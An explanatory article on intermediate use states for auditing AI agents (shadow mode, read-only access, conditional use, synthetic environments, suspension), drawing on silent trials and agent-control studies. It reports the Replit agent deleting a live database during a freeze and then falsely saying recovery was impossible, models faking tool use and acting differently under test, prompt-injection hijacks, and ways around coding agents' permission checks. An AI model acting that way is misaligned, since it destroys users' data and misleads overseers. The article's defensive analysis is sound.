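# Intermediate use states for AI agents under audit: shadow mode, read-only, conditional use, synthetic environments and suspension

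## What lies between approving an AI agent and rejecting it?

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a language model at its core, that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change things outside it. An organisation that audits an agent can approve it, reject it, or choose something in between. The organisation can let the agent propose actions that nobody carries out, let it read live data but not change it, let it act within stated limits, confine it to an artificial environment, or suspend it. Each of these is a use state, which defines what the agent may currently do, either overall or in one part of its behaviour. Much of the literature on use states consists of proposals, and measurements from deployed agents are rarer.

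A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service agent that answers questions about orders, drafts replies to complaints, issues refunds and deletes accounts on request. To find a late parcel, the agent sends a request to the order database and reads the result. To refund a customer, it sends a request to the payment system, which transfers the money. Each such request is a tool call. The retailer can apologize for a wrong answer about a parcel, but it may not be able to recover the money from a wrong refund or restore a wrongly deleted account. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes agents of this general kind in production, handling matters such as card delivery.

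### Agents, tool calls and audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, start from a broader definition by the standards body ISO, which defines an agent as any automated entity that can sense and respond to its surroundings and acts to achieve goals. They treat "agentic" as a matter of degree. A procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without approval between steps is highly agentic. A classifier that scores an application for a human decider ranks low on the same scale, and in their view needs only a conventional model audit.

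NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards agency published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts an agent's tools into those for perception, reasoning and action. The retailer's order lookup is a perception tool, and its refund tool is an action tool.

An agent's tool calls go to other programs, so the organisation can check them on the way. In the system behind *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a service compares each call with the organisation's written policy. For each call, it can answer allow, deny, or something in between, which is to require a human's approval first. A component outside the agent, called an enforcement point, then lets the call through or blocks it.

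An audit is a structured examination of what an agent does and may do, and it ends in a decision about the agent's use. Researchers use the word for two different activities. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing past behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) defines it as estimating how well an agent would perform under its intended conditions of use. A decision about use requires this estimate, which is often best based on a record of past behaviour, and a new agent has no such record.

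### Why a single yes or no fits agents badly

Approving an agent puts it on live systems before anyone has evidence from live use. Nian and colleagues point out that, before deployment, an auditor can inspect the agent's code and configuration but not how it behaves in use. Tests provide some of the missing evidence, and OpenAI has published unusually direct figures on how much.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response in each, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted again in real traffic. Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour type and model release, the forecast and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), so testing before release is useful. But some forecasts were far off. The largest error for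 GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the live one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly faithful setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

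Ordinary tests are also easy to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. This matters if models behave differently when tested. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that agents may do so, and that unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to assess security risks fully before deployment.

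Rejecting the agent avoids the exposure but also prevents anyone from gathering the missing evidence. Williams and colleagues describe this dilemma for agents that use many tools. Rebuilding the exact state of every outside system may be infeasible, but letting an untested model act on the live systems could cause the harms that the test should predict. The retailer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It cannot easily simulate its payment provider, its couriers and its customers' reactions, and it wants to find wrongful deletions before the affected customers report them.

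The agent also changes after the decision. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists updates to the model, prompt, tools, configuration, stored memory, learned skills and subagents, among others. Some of these changes are outside the organisation's control. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that model providers release new versions. Meanwhile, the organisation itself adjusts prompts, and its document collections grow. An agent approved in March may therefore be materially different by June.

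An approval can also stop being justified even though the agent hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluation assumed a certain level of market volatility. If a severe disruption breaks that assumption, the proposed system would limit the agent to smaller positions, require human approval for each trade, or allow the agent only to make recommendations. Shajari's test on a simulated broker shows that the software can apply such rules, but it provides little evidence of how much harm they prevent in practice.

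The six agencies describe a hypothetical case similar to the retailer's. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, adds an outside scheduling component without a proper review, and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over that component can use the outdated permissions to reach account functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment instead, in which an agent gains access and independence as evaluation supports it and loses them after failures. This is expert advice, and the agencies offer no measurements of how well it works.

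Rejecting an agent outright can still be the right decision. The same agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether simplifying or dropping a process would be better than automating it. Intermediate states also cost money, since the retailer may be paying for both the agent and the staff who still do all the work. The case for intermediate states is strongest when the agent would be valuable, its risks depend on live conditions, and its jobs differ as much as answering parcel questions and deleting accounts. The retailer may then want a separate state for each behavioural unit, meaning each separately identifiable part of what the agent does.

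### The five use states

The table defines the states in their pure form. The last column assumes that the enforcement point works.

| Use state | What the agent may read | What it may change | Who does the real work | What evidence results | What harm remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Real cases, plus the live data they require | Nothing; a log keeps its proposals | Staff or the existing system | Proposed actions on real cases, for comparison with what staff did | Leaks of the data it reads |
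| Read-only | Live data within its access rights | Nothing | People, who may rely on its reports | Accuracy and usefulness of its reports on live data | Leaks; bad decisions by people who trust a wrong report |
| Conditional use | Live data within stated limits | Live systems within stated limits, such as a value cap or human approval | The agent inside the limits, people outside them | Real consequences of real actions, but only inside the limits | Any harm that fits inside the limits; careless approvals |
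| Synthetic environment | Invented data only | Anything inside the artificial copy | Staff or the existing system | Behaviour with full powers, under artificial conditions | Little direct harm; false confidence if the copy is unrealistic |
| Suspension | Nothing | Nothing | Staff or the existing system | No new behaviour; only existing records | Loss of the service; continuing effects of earlier actions |

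Usage in the literature is looser than this. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes shadow mode as running the agent on real inputs while blocking its side effects, and labels it a "read-only deployment". Both states block changes, but they differ in whether anybody uses the output. In shadow mode, the retailer's agent might propose a £40 refund, and the proposal goes into a log while an employee decides the case without seeing it. In the read-only state, the agent tells the employee that the parcel never arrived, and the employee acts on that. The distinction deserves its own row because recommendations can have consequential effects "even without execution" (*AI-GRACE*, 2026).

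In shadow mode, an organisation knows about the agent and deliberately keeps its actions from taking effect. "Shadow AI" describes the opposite situation. Aona AI, a vendor, applies that term to AI use outside the controls that an organisation believes it has, such as a workflow that one department builds from a browser extension and somebody's personal access key.

### Why the states do not form a ladder

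The intermediate states do not form a simple ranking from most to least restricted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical sequence for automated controllers: tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin (a software model of the real system), shadow mode, a small live release, and full deployment. This is a sensible timetable because exposure of the real system grows late and slowly, but it does not accurately describe what the agent may do at each stage.

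Shajari supplies the exact relation. Write A ⪯ B when state A is no more permissive than state B in any respect that the organisation governs. It follows that every request satisfying A also satisfies B:

{q : q satisfies A} ⊆ {q : q satisfies B}

Use states are only partially ordered by how permissive they are, which means that some pairs can't be ranked. For example, an agent with read-only access to a retailer's live orders can look up a customer's real address but can't delete an account. An agent in a synthetic environment can delete an invented account but has no real address to look up. Each state permits something the other doesn't, so neither is more permissive.

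Shajari's order covers only consequential requests, so on that count a sealed synthetic environment, where the agent can delete only invented accounts, permits nothing and ranks at the bottom beside suspension. That ranking is reasonable if the only concern is harm. Even so, the states do not form a single ladder, because the live ones cannot always be ranked against each other. Suppose one version of the retailer's agent may refund up to £20 but sees only the orders of the customer in the conversation, while another may change nothing but can search every order in the database. The first can lose money, and the second can leak every customer's address. Reading counts as consequential here because Shajari includes disclosure among the effects that may need control.

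An auditor also cares about evidence, and a synthetic environment provides far more of it than suspension does. The retailer can watch its agent handle ten thousand invented deletion requests, some of them fraudulent, and learn things that read-only access to live orders would not reveal. Read-only access, however, exposes the agent to misspelt names, duplicate accounts and odd courier status codes that nobody thought to include in the synthetic environment. *Screen Before You Serve* draws a similar contrast from work on production agents: a live trial measures outcomes directly but exposes customers to the change being tested, while synthetic responses to tool calls can reveal failures before they reach customers.

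NIST constructs its grid differently. One axis runs from read-only through constrained writing to unrestricted writing, and the other separates trusted from untrusted environments. A research agent that only reads, but reads the open internet, is in one corner, and a coding agent that writes freely in a trusted code repository is in the opposite one. Which is safer depends on which risks the organisation is most concerned about. Shajari calls moves between such states lateral reconfigurations, and rules for promotion and demotion have to allow for them.

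### Capability, permission and supervision

What an agent can do, what it is allowed to do, and how closely a person supervises it are separate matters, though discussions of "autonomy" often conflate them. The retailer's agent may be capable of deleting accounts, but the retailer can still withhold the deletion tool. For the refunds it allows the agent to make, the retailer can have an employee check every one, one in fifty, or none.

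Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, concentrate on supervision. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and describe five roles for the user:

- An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes.
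- An approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action.
- An observer can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that developers can choose among these roles without changing the model, tools or environment. The paper is a conceptual essay with no experiment, but its examples distinguish how closely an agent is supervised from how powerful its tools are. An agent with only a calculator can run all day without supervision, while one with many powerful tools can stop to ask its user at every turn. They also allow that full autonomy may be justifiable in a closed environment whose consequences cannot reach the outside world. This is the synthetic state, in which the agent can have the least supervision but has no permission to act on anything real.

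In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil give each system a capability level, from C1 to C5, for what it can do and an Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, for what it may do. At A2 the agent only advises, at A3 it acts under supervision, and at A4 it pursues a goal without step-by-step oversight. They report that the company holds two deployed systems below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It is capable of A4 but runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could run at A3 but only advises, because a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the part is down a well. The company could move the first system between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability.

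These are observed deployments, but the evidence is a company's account of its own decisions, and Zheng and colleagues leave evaluating the framework across applications to future work. Their scale also merges two of the three ideas. A3 means both that the agent acts and that somebody watches, but the retailer may want small refunds to go through unwatched while an employee reads every draft reply. The scale has no separate level for shadow mode or the synthetic environment.

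Assigning a single level can be misleading for existing products too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers but without testing the products. It found that one product can span several levels, with ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" function in the same product ranging from level 3 to level 5. The controls are often too coarse to match this variation in behaviour. On some of the business platforms in the index, the only way to stop an agent is to stop all of them or withdraw the deployment.

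## What does shadow mode show, and what does it miss?

Shadow mode lets an organisation see how an agent handles real cases before the agent can change anything. Hospitals have the best-documented experience with it, but mostly with models that make a single prediction per patient. An agent that takes many steps is harder to test this way, because its next steps would depend on the results of actions that shadow mode never carries out.

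### How a shadow run works

Suppose a customer tells the retailer that a parcel never arrived. A shadow run then has five steps:

1. The system copies the customer's message. The original goes to an employee as usual, and the copy goes to the agent.
2. The agent works on the copy. Its order lookups reach the live database, since it can't handle the case without them, so it could still leak what it reads.
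3. The enforcement point intercepts every action that would change something. If the agent requests a £40 refund, no money moves. The agent may need a reply before it can continue, in which case the software has to invent one.
4. A log records the proposed refund, the time and the information the agent had.
5. The retailer compares the proposal with what the employee did, and later with the outcome. If the parcel turns up two days later, the refund was unnecessary, whoever proposed it.

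The quality of the log limits what anyone can learn from it. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for teams that automate work in code repositories, recommends saving each prediction when the decision is made instead of reconstructing it from logs afterwards. It also recommends recording who made each later correction, and whether that was a person or a program. Otherwise, a script that closes old complaints in bulk could look like hundreds of considered decisions by employees.

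Comparing the agent's work with the employee's can take a lot of effort. Software can check whether both refunded the same amount, but two good replies to a complaint may share few sentences. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of surveyed teams relied on people to check their agents' output, and 52% used a language model as a judge.

GitHub's guide also separates some arrangements that people often call by the same name. Its rollout starts with report-only runs, in which the workflow proposes no writes. "Staged" runs come next and preview the proposed writes for maintainers to judge. In "shadow evaluation", the workflow makes real writes, but to a disposable target outside production. Direct writes to the live system come last.

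GitHub's staged runs are therefore the closest to shadow mode in the usual sense, as long as nobody acts on the previews. Its shadow evaluation is more like a synthetic environment, although live events can trigger it. A preview tests only the decision, so it might show that the retailer's agent was right to propose a £40 refund, but not that the payment request would go through twice after a timeout. GitHub recommends shadow evaluation for finding such faults, including duplicate actions, runs that interfere with each other and wrong permissions. This is practical guidance, and GitHub gives no figures on how many faults each step finds.

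Organisations can also write the restriction into software. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, includes a sample policy that handles output according to the workspace's mode. In "shadow" mode the system only records the output, and in "trial" mode it sends all output for full human review.

### What hospitals have found in silent trials

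Medical researchers use several names for shadow mode, including silent trial, silent evaluation and shadow trial (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). The model receives data from current patients, but the clinicians treating them can't see its predictions.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually clear example. The paper's model reads kidney ultrasound images from infants with hydronephrosis, which is kidney swelling caused by poor urine drainage, and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images, which the team had kept out of training. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It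 is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

From August to December 2020, clinicians treated their patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit. The model's AUC was 0.50 on 523 kidneys from 150 patients. At the threshold the team had chosen in advance, it flagged every kidney as obstructed, although 387 were not.

Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61 weeks for the original patients, the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped, raising the AUC to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUC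 rose to 0.84 from the images alone and 0.85 with age and side included.

The team had used these same patients to find the fault, so the 0.85 may be slightly too high. They then retrained the model on the old and new data together and tested it more fairly in a second silent trial, where it scored 0.91 on another 711 kidneys from 202 patients. At the chosen threshold, it found 97% of the obstructed kidneys but flagged 46% of the unobstructed ones.

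The trial caught a complete failure without affecting any child's treatment, but it may have taken more effort than was needed to find a difference in file formats. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI as an intervention* that comparing the two sets of data beforehand could have saved time and resources. An organisation that plans a shadow run should probably do this comparison first, and keep the run for problems that are harder to find.

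Silent trials work best when the outcome is known quickly and takes no extra effort to collect. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one such trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, and the hospital's records later showed the actual lengths of stay. Clinicians couldn't see the predictions, so they couldn't affect when a child went home.

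Cancer detection is harder to assess in shadow mode. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial system in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. Over about two months, it analysed 13,802 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested. The researchers couldn't follow these patients for long and didn't check each one for cancer, so they assumed that 1% had a detectable lung cancer. They used 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer to estimate how many cancers the system would find.

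The shadow run gave a realistic estimate of workload. If the trusts had prioritised every X-ray with any of 41 serious findings, 38% of the X-rays would have joined the urgent queue. A shorter list of 32 findings, chosen with clinicians' help, cut this to 22%, while the share of known cancers flagged fell only from 97% to 96%. The trusts could therefore choose their settings before the system affected anyone. But the run couldn't show which cancers the system had missed among the 13,802.

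*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) identified 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria for a silent trial. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the model's output against what on-site clinicians established about the patients, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. The studies also reported relatively little about how staff would work with the tools. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for such trials exist and quotes Tikhomirov's complaint that some trials used metrics with no clinical use.

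These trials mostly tested predictive models. They are good evidence that hospitals can use live data to find faults that earlier tests miss, without affecting patients. They provide much less evidence about agents, which look something up, act on it, and then decide what to do next.

### Results from agents

There are few published results from language-model agents in shadow mode, although many people recommend the method. Koch and Wellbrock (2026) consider it the most important discipline for smaller companies that introduce agents, but their paper, *The Integrator Advantage*, is conceptual and has no field data.

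*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment with embodied agents, which control a physical body such as a robot. Each proposed upgrade was tested in an isolated sandbox and then ran in shadow mode. The sandbox caught 60% of the regressions (things that got worse after an upgrade) that the two stages found, and the shadow stage caught the other 40%. Instability when an agent retried a failed action appeared under live timing but never in the sandbox, which supports using both stages. The percentages cover only regressions that one of the stages found, so they don't show how many got past both.

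*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a production system that comes close to shadow mode. The system supplies reference answers, but human auditors still review every case. When at least five errors have the same root cause, developers revise the rules. A reference answer can influence the auditor checking it, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if the auditors worked blind. Yet the plan is to use that agreement to decide which cases can gradually skip human review. The system is also an imperfect example of a language-model agent, since the deployed version runs on fixed rules and its language-model fallback is dormant.

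### What happens after the agent and the employee diverge?

Suppose a customer complains about a broken lamp. The agent proposes asking for a photograph, but the employee refunds the money straight away. The customer never receives the agent's request, so nobody knows whether they would have sent a photograph, what it would have shown, or how the agent would have handled the rest of the case.

A model that scores an X-ray doesn't have this problem, because the patient's condition doesn't depend on the score. Some simpler software has a mild form of it. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a program that chooses between outside service providers. In two incidents, the program recommended provider B in shadow mode while the existing system kept sending requests to provider A, whose service had degraded. The log shows that A was a bad choice at the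 time, but not that B would have handled the requests properly, because B never received them.

With an agent, this uncertainty builds up over the course of a case. Suppose that the agent's action matches the employee's with probability p at each of n steps, and that the steps are independent. The probability that the whole case matches is then pⁿ. With 95% agreement per step and 20 steps:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

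So only about 36% of cases match throughout. On average, a case has about 12 matching steps before its first mismatch or its end. For 90% of 20-step cases to match throughout, agreement per step would have to be about 99.5%.

Real steps are rarely independent, which can greatly change the share of cases that match throughout. With 20 steps per case and 95% agreement per step, 95% of cases match throughout if all the disagreements fall in the other 5%, but none do if every case has exactly one mismatch. An organisation should therefore count the cases that match throughout rather than infer their number from the average.

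The retailer has two obvious ways to continue after a mismatch, and both have drawbacks. It can invent the customer's reply and let the agent carry on, but the rest of the run is then a simulation whose accuracy depends on the invented replies. Or it can discard the agent's action, show the agent what the employee did, and ask for its next move. Every step can then be compared, but the agent never has to deal with its own mistakes because it is always returned to the employee's path. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for ChatGPT avoided the problem by generating only the new model's next response in each past conversation.

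An auditor could count matches in a shadow log more strictly by ignoring any that come after the first disagreement. After that point, the two systems may be in different situations, so an apparent match may be a coincidence. *LEAP* (2026) uses a similar rule to speed up agents. A draft model proposes several actions in advance, and the target model, whose decisions are final, then generates its own for comparison. A proposal matches only if it names the same tool with the same arguments. The system keeps the matches before the first disagreement, adds the target model's own next action, and discards the rest.

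Joshi and colleagues recommend a statistical remedy called off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would happen if a new system made the decisions. A common version uses cases in which people did what the system would have done, and gives more weight to those that would otherwise be underrepresented. This can work well for a single decision, but few cases will match at every step of a 20-step task. If employees never do what the agent proposes, there are no outcomes to weight. Joshi and colleagues also warn that the method's assumptions may not hold in practice.

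### Why agreement with people is not correctness

A shadow run usually treats what people did as the right answer, but people make mistakes. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. They acknowledge that whether a patient has surgery depends partly on the patient's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. If a surgeon operated needlessly, a model that correctly disagreed would be scored as wrong.

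Sometimes the right answer is unknown because nobody checked. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a test of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only with an echocardiogram, which is more expensive and which many patients never have. The records therefore can't show how the model performs on patients whose doctors never thought to order an echocardiogram, though these are the patients it could help most. The retailer would have a similar gap if it investigated fraud only in refunds that an employee already found suspicious.

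*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) measured how misleading agreement with a production model can be. The study compared a small language model with the production model on decisions to approve or reject home-care workers for an outreach. The two models disagreed on 77 of 880 cases. A professional scheduler then judged all 77, along with 115 cases on which the models agreed, without knowing which model had made which decision. The scheduler sided with the small model in 48 of the disagreements and with the production model in 29. Treating the production model's decisions as correct would have counted all 77 disagreements as errors by the small model.

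The scheduler's judgements also showed that the small model wrongly approved more unsuitable workers (27.3% against 19.9%), although it wrongly rejected far fewer suitable ones (2.4% against 9.8%). Its rate of wrongful approvals had looked flat when measured against the production model's own decisions. This was one scheduler's opinion in one business, but the procedure is worth copying. A blinded expert should judge the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, because both models can make the same mistake.

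### How people would react to the agent

Shadow mode protects people by keeping the agent's output away from them, so it can't show what they would do with that output. An employee might approve a wrong refund because the agent sounded confident, or ignore good advice after a few bad suggestions. Bramley and colleagues mention that their design eliminated the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but this also meant they couldn't measure it. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found signs of automation bias, along with extra work for staff and tools that fitted poorly into their routines.

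Shadow mode also can't show how customers react to an agent or how much time it saves. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports a live, controlled comparison with a workflow run entirely by people. The agent handled 45% of support sessions from start to finish, and the time operators spent per customer fell by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. Operators who graded the results blind found no significant change in correctness. A shadow run could have estimated how often the agent would choose the right procedure, but it could not have measured the time saved, because the operators would still have been doing all the work.

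Schultzberg (2026) examines tests without users at Spotify in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* and concludes that such tests can predict these reactions, but only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and can stop being true. Noise can also make a good test look poor. In Schultzberg's example, the test explains 24% of the variation in live results by a naive estimate, but the true figure is 60%. So a weak correlation between shadow results and later live results doesn't prove that the shadow run was useless.

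### Shadowing a control instead of the agent

An organisation can also run a new control, a rule or program that will decide which of an agent's actions go through, in shadow mode. The control records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing, so the agent's actions still take effect within whatever limits already apply. If the retailer shadows a new refund check, the check logs a wrong refund but the customer still receives it, whereas shadowing the agent itself would prevent the refund from being issued.

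Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, propose a four-stage rollout for software that allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person for review:

- **Observe:** the system logs actions without judging them.
- **Shadow:** the software makes decisions that have no effect, and reviewers look at where these differ from existing practice.
- **Selective enforcement:** the organisation enforces clear rules for actions it understands well, and people continue to review ambiguous ones.
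- **Broad enforcement:** coverage expands once the organisation understands the differences, the review workload and how to handle incidents.

Tests by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest why the shadow stage would be useful. In 150 constructed cases, two human annotators independently allowed the same 80 actions, but the software sent 30 of those 80 for review. It allowed nothing that the annotators would have stopped. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many unnecessary reviews can lead teams to bypass a control or approve requests mechanically. A shadow run would reveal the excess before anyone had to review it. However, they tested the software on synthetic and constructed cases, so the four-stage rollout remains a recommendation.

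*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports live results for one control, a new safety gate that ran in shadow mode for more than 11 days, covering 30,204 calls. The gate agreed with the old rules 99.47% of the time. Zhang and Jiang classed 157 of the disagreements as extra catches by the new gate and four as cases where it blocked too much. On those figures, nearly all the evidence for replacing the old rules came from the half a percent of calls where they disagreed. But Zhang and Jiang did the classification themselves, knowing which system had made each decision, and the disagreements can't reveal harmful calls that both systems let through.

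*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run that quickly proved useful. A new check on a live language-model agent looked for repetitive boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. On its first production run, it raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. With enforcement on, the false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that same day, and the check then ran for 26 days without raising any alarm. This is good evidence that the check won't bother people needlessly, but not that it catches fabrications in live use, since it caught none in those 26 days. The evidence that it can catch them comes from an offline test, in which it caught six out of six.

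Shadowing a control also causes divergence, because the agent never has to respond to being blocked. When a shadowed check would have blocked a refund, the real agent still receives confirmation of the payment and moves on to the next customer. If the check had been enforced, the agent would have received a refusal and might have asked an employee for help, given up, or split the refund into two smaller ones that the check would allow.

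## Can a read-only agent do harm?

A read-only restriction, if it holds, prevents the retailer's agent from issuing a wrong refund or deleting an account. The agent can still leak what it reads, run up costs and mislead the employees who act on its reports. The restriction also doesn't always hold, because some ways of making an agent read-only are much weaker than others.

### The Replit incident

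In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an app. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, eleven times in capital letters.

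Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing and had run commands without permission. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can give a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour. The technical failure is clearer. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, the agent could write to it, and the freeze existed only as text in a conversation.

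The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it anyway, but SaaStr writes that the false report nearly stopped him. An agent without write access could have made the same false report.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post quoted by NDTV and said the company had started automatically separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) release notes, the agent could now consult the company's documentation, which SaaStr had wanted because the agent had been wrong about recovery. Replit's *Plan Mode* describes a setting in which users can ask questions and draw up task lists without changing code or data. Replit's *February 13, 2026* (2026) update let the agent query the live database again, but only to read it.

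The agent now reads live data through a replica, a separate copy that Replit keeps up to date and that accepts no changes. It can still change the live database in one indirect way. If it restructures the development database, for example by deleting a column, Replit applies the same change to the live one when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Some copied apps continued to share one database between their development and published versions until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026.

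SaaStr thought that separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that a planning mode could enforce a freeze. That seems right, because a planning mode restricts the agent only while somebody keeps it on, whereas separate databases protect the live data in every mode.

### Where can an organisation impose the restriction?

An organisation can make an agent read-only in at least four places. They differ most when the agent makes a mistake or when somebody manipulates it through prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. For the retailer's agent, that text could be in a customer's complaint or on a courier's web page.

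| Where the restriction is | How it works | Does it survive a mistaken agent? | Does it survive a manipulated agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The organisation tells the agent to change nothing | Not reliably | No; the attacker's text can override it |
| Tool list | The system offers the agent only tools that read | Yes, if none of the remaining tools can write | Yes, on the same condition, but data may still leak |
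| Credentials | The agent's account has only read rights | Yes, unless the agent finds a more powerful password | Yes, with the same exception, but data may still leak |
| Database or network | A replica refuses all changes, or a firewall blocks outgoing connections | Yes, for that database or network | Yes; a firewall can also prevent leaks |

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) tests a system that uses several of these layers. The system tells the agent which tools are available for the current task, keeps a list of forbidden tools outside the agent, and checks each tool call before it runs. In one test, an injected instruction led a small language model to request a shell command (a text command to the operating system), and the check outside the agent blocked it. Across 500 automated tasks, the check blocked all 70 requests to run shell commands.

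The same system barely helped on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack agents that handle email, banking and similar work. Attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without the system and 88.9% with it. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in the text that tools return, whereas their system controls which tools the agent calls. Many such attacks also need only an ordinary tool, such as one that sends email, so a check outside the agent will miss them unless its list of what to block covers them.

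Tool lists can also permit more than they seem to. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns developers that its list of "allowed" tools approves those tools in advance but doesn't forbid the others. If a developer lists only the reading tool and switches off permission prompts, the agent can still write files and run commands. Anthropic also warns that a rule protecting a folder stops the agent's own file tools and some common shell commands, but the agent can still run a script that opens the files itself. To stop the script, the operating system has to enforce the rule.

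Restricting credentials avoids this problem, because the database checks the account's rights no matter which tool or script sends the request. If the retailer's agent logs in with an account that can only read orders, the database will refuse to delete one. The main weakness is that the agent may find other credentials. Replit notes that the text an app uses to connect to its database includes the password, and tells users not to paste it into a chat. An agent allowed to read every configuration file could find such a password and use it to gain write access.

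In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) show why the outermost layer is valuable. They distinguish checks on individual requests from boundaries around a resource, such as a sandbox that limits what any running program can reach. In controlled tests, they found ways around the request checks of two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode. Codex's sandbox still prevented the agent from deleting files outside its working folder without approval. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so its agent could delete those files without approval.

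### Planning modes in coding agents

Many coding agents have a planning mode, in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes before getting permission to make them. The mode's name is not a reliable indication of what the agent can do in it.

Chen and colleagues measured this for OpenCode and Gemini CLI by inspecting the software and running experiments with synthetic data. They used a list of 599 outcomes that an organisation might want to control, such as reading a file of credentials or deleting a file outside the project. OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes in its planning mode as in its normal mode. The planning mode blocked the usual tool for editing files but left the shell available, and the agent could also hand work to other agents that had shell access. Gemini CLI's planning mode removed the shell, which cut the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.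 The agent could reach most of those 76 just by reading. These counts show what is possible in particular versions, not how often it happens or how much damage it does.

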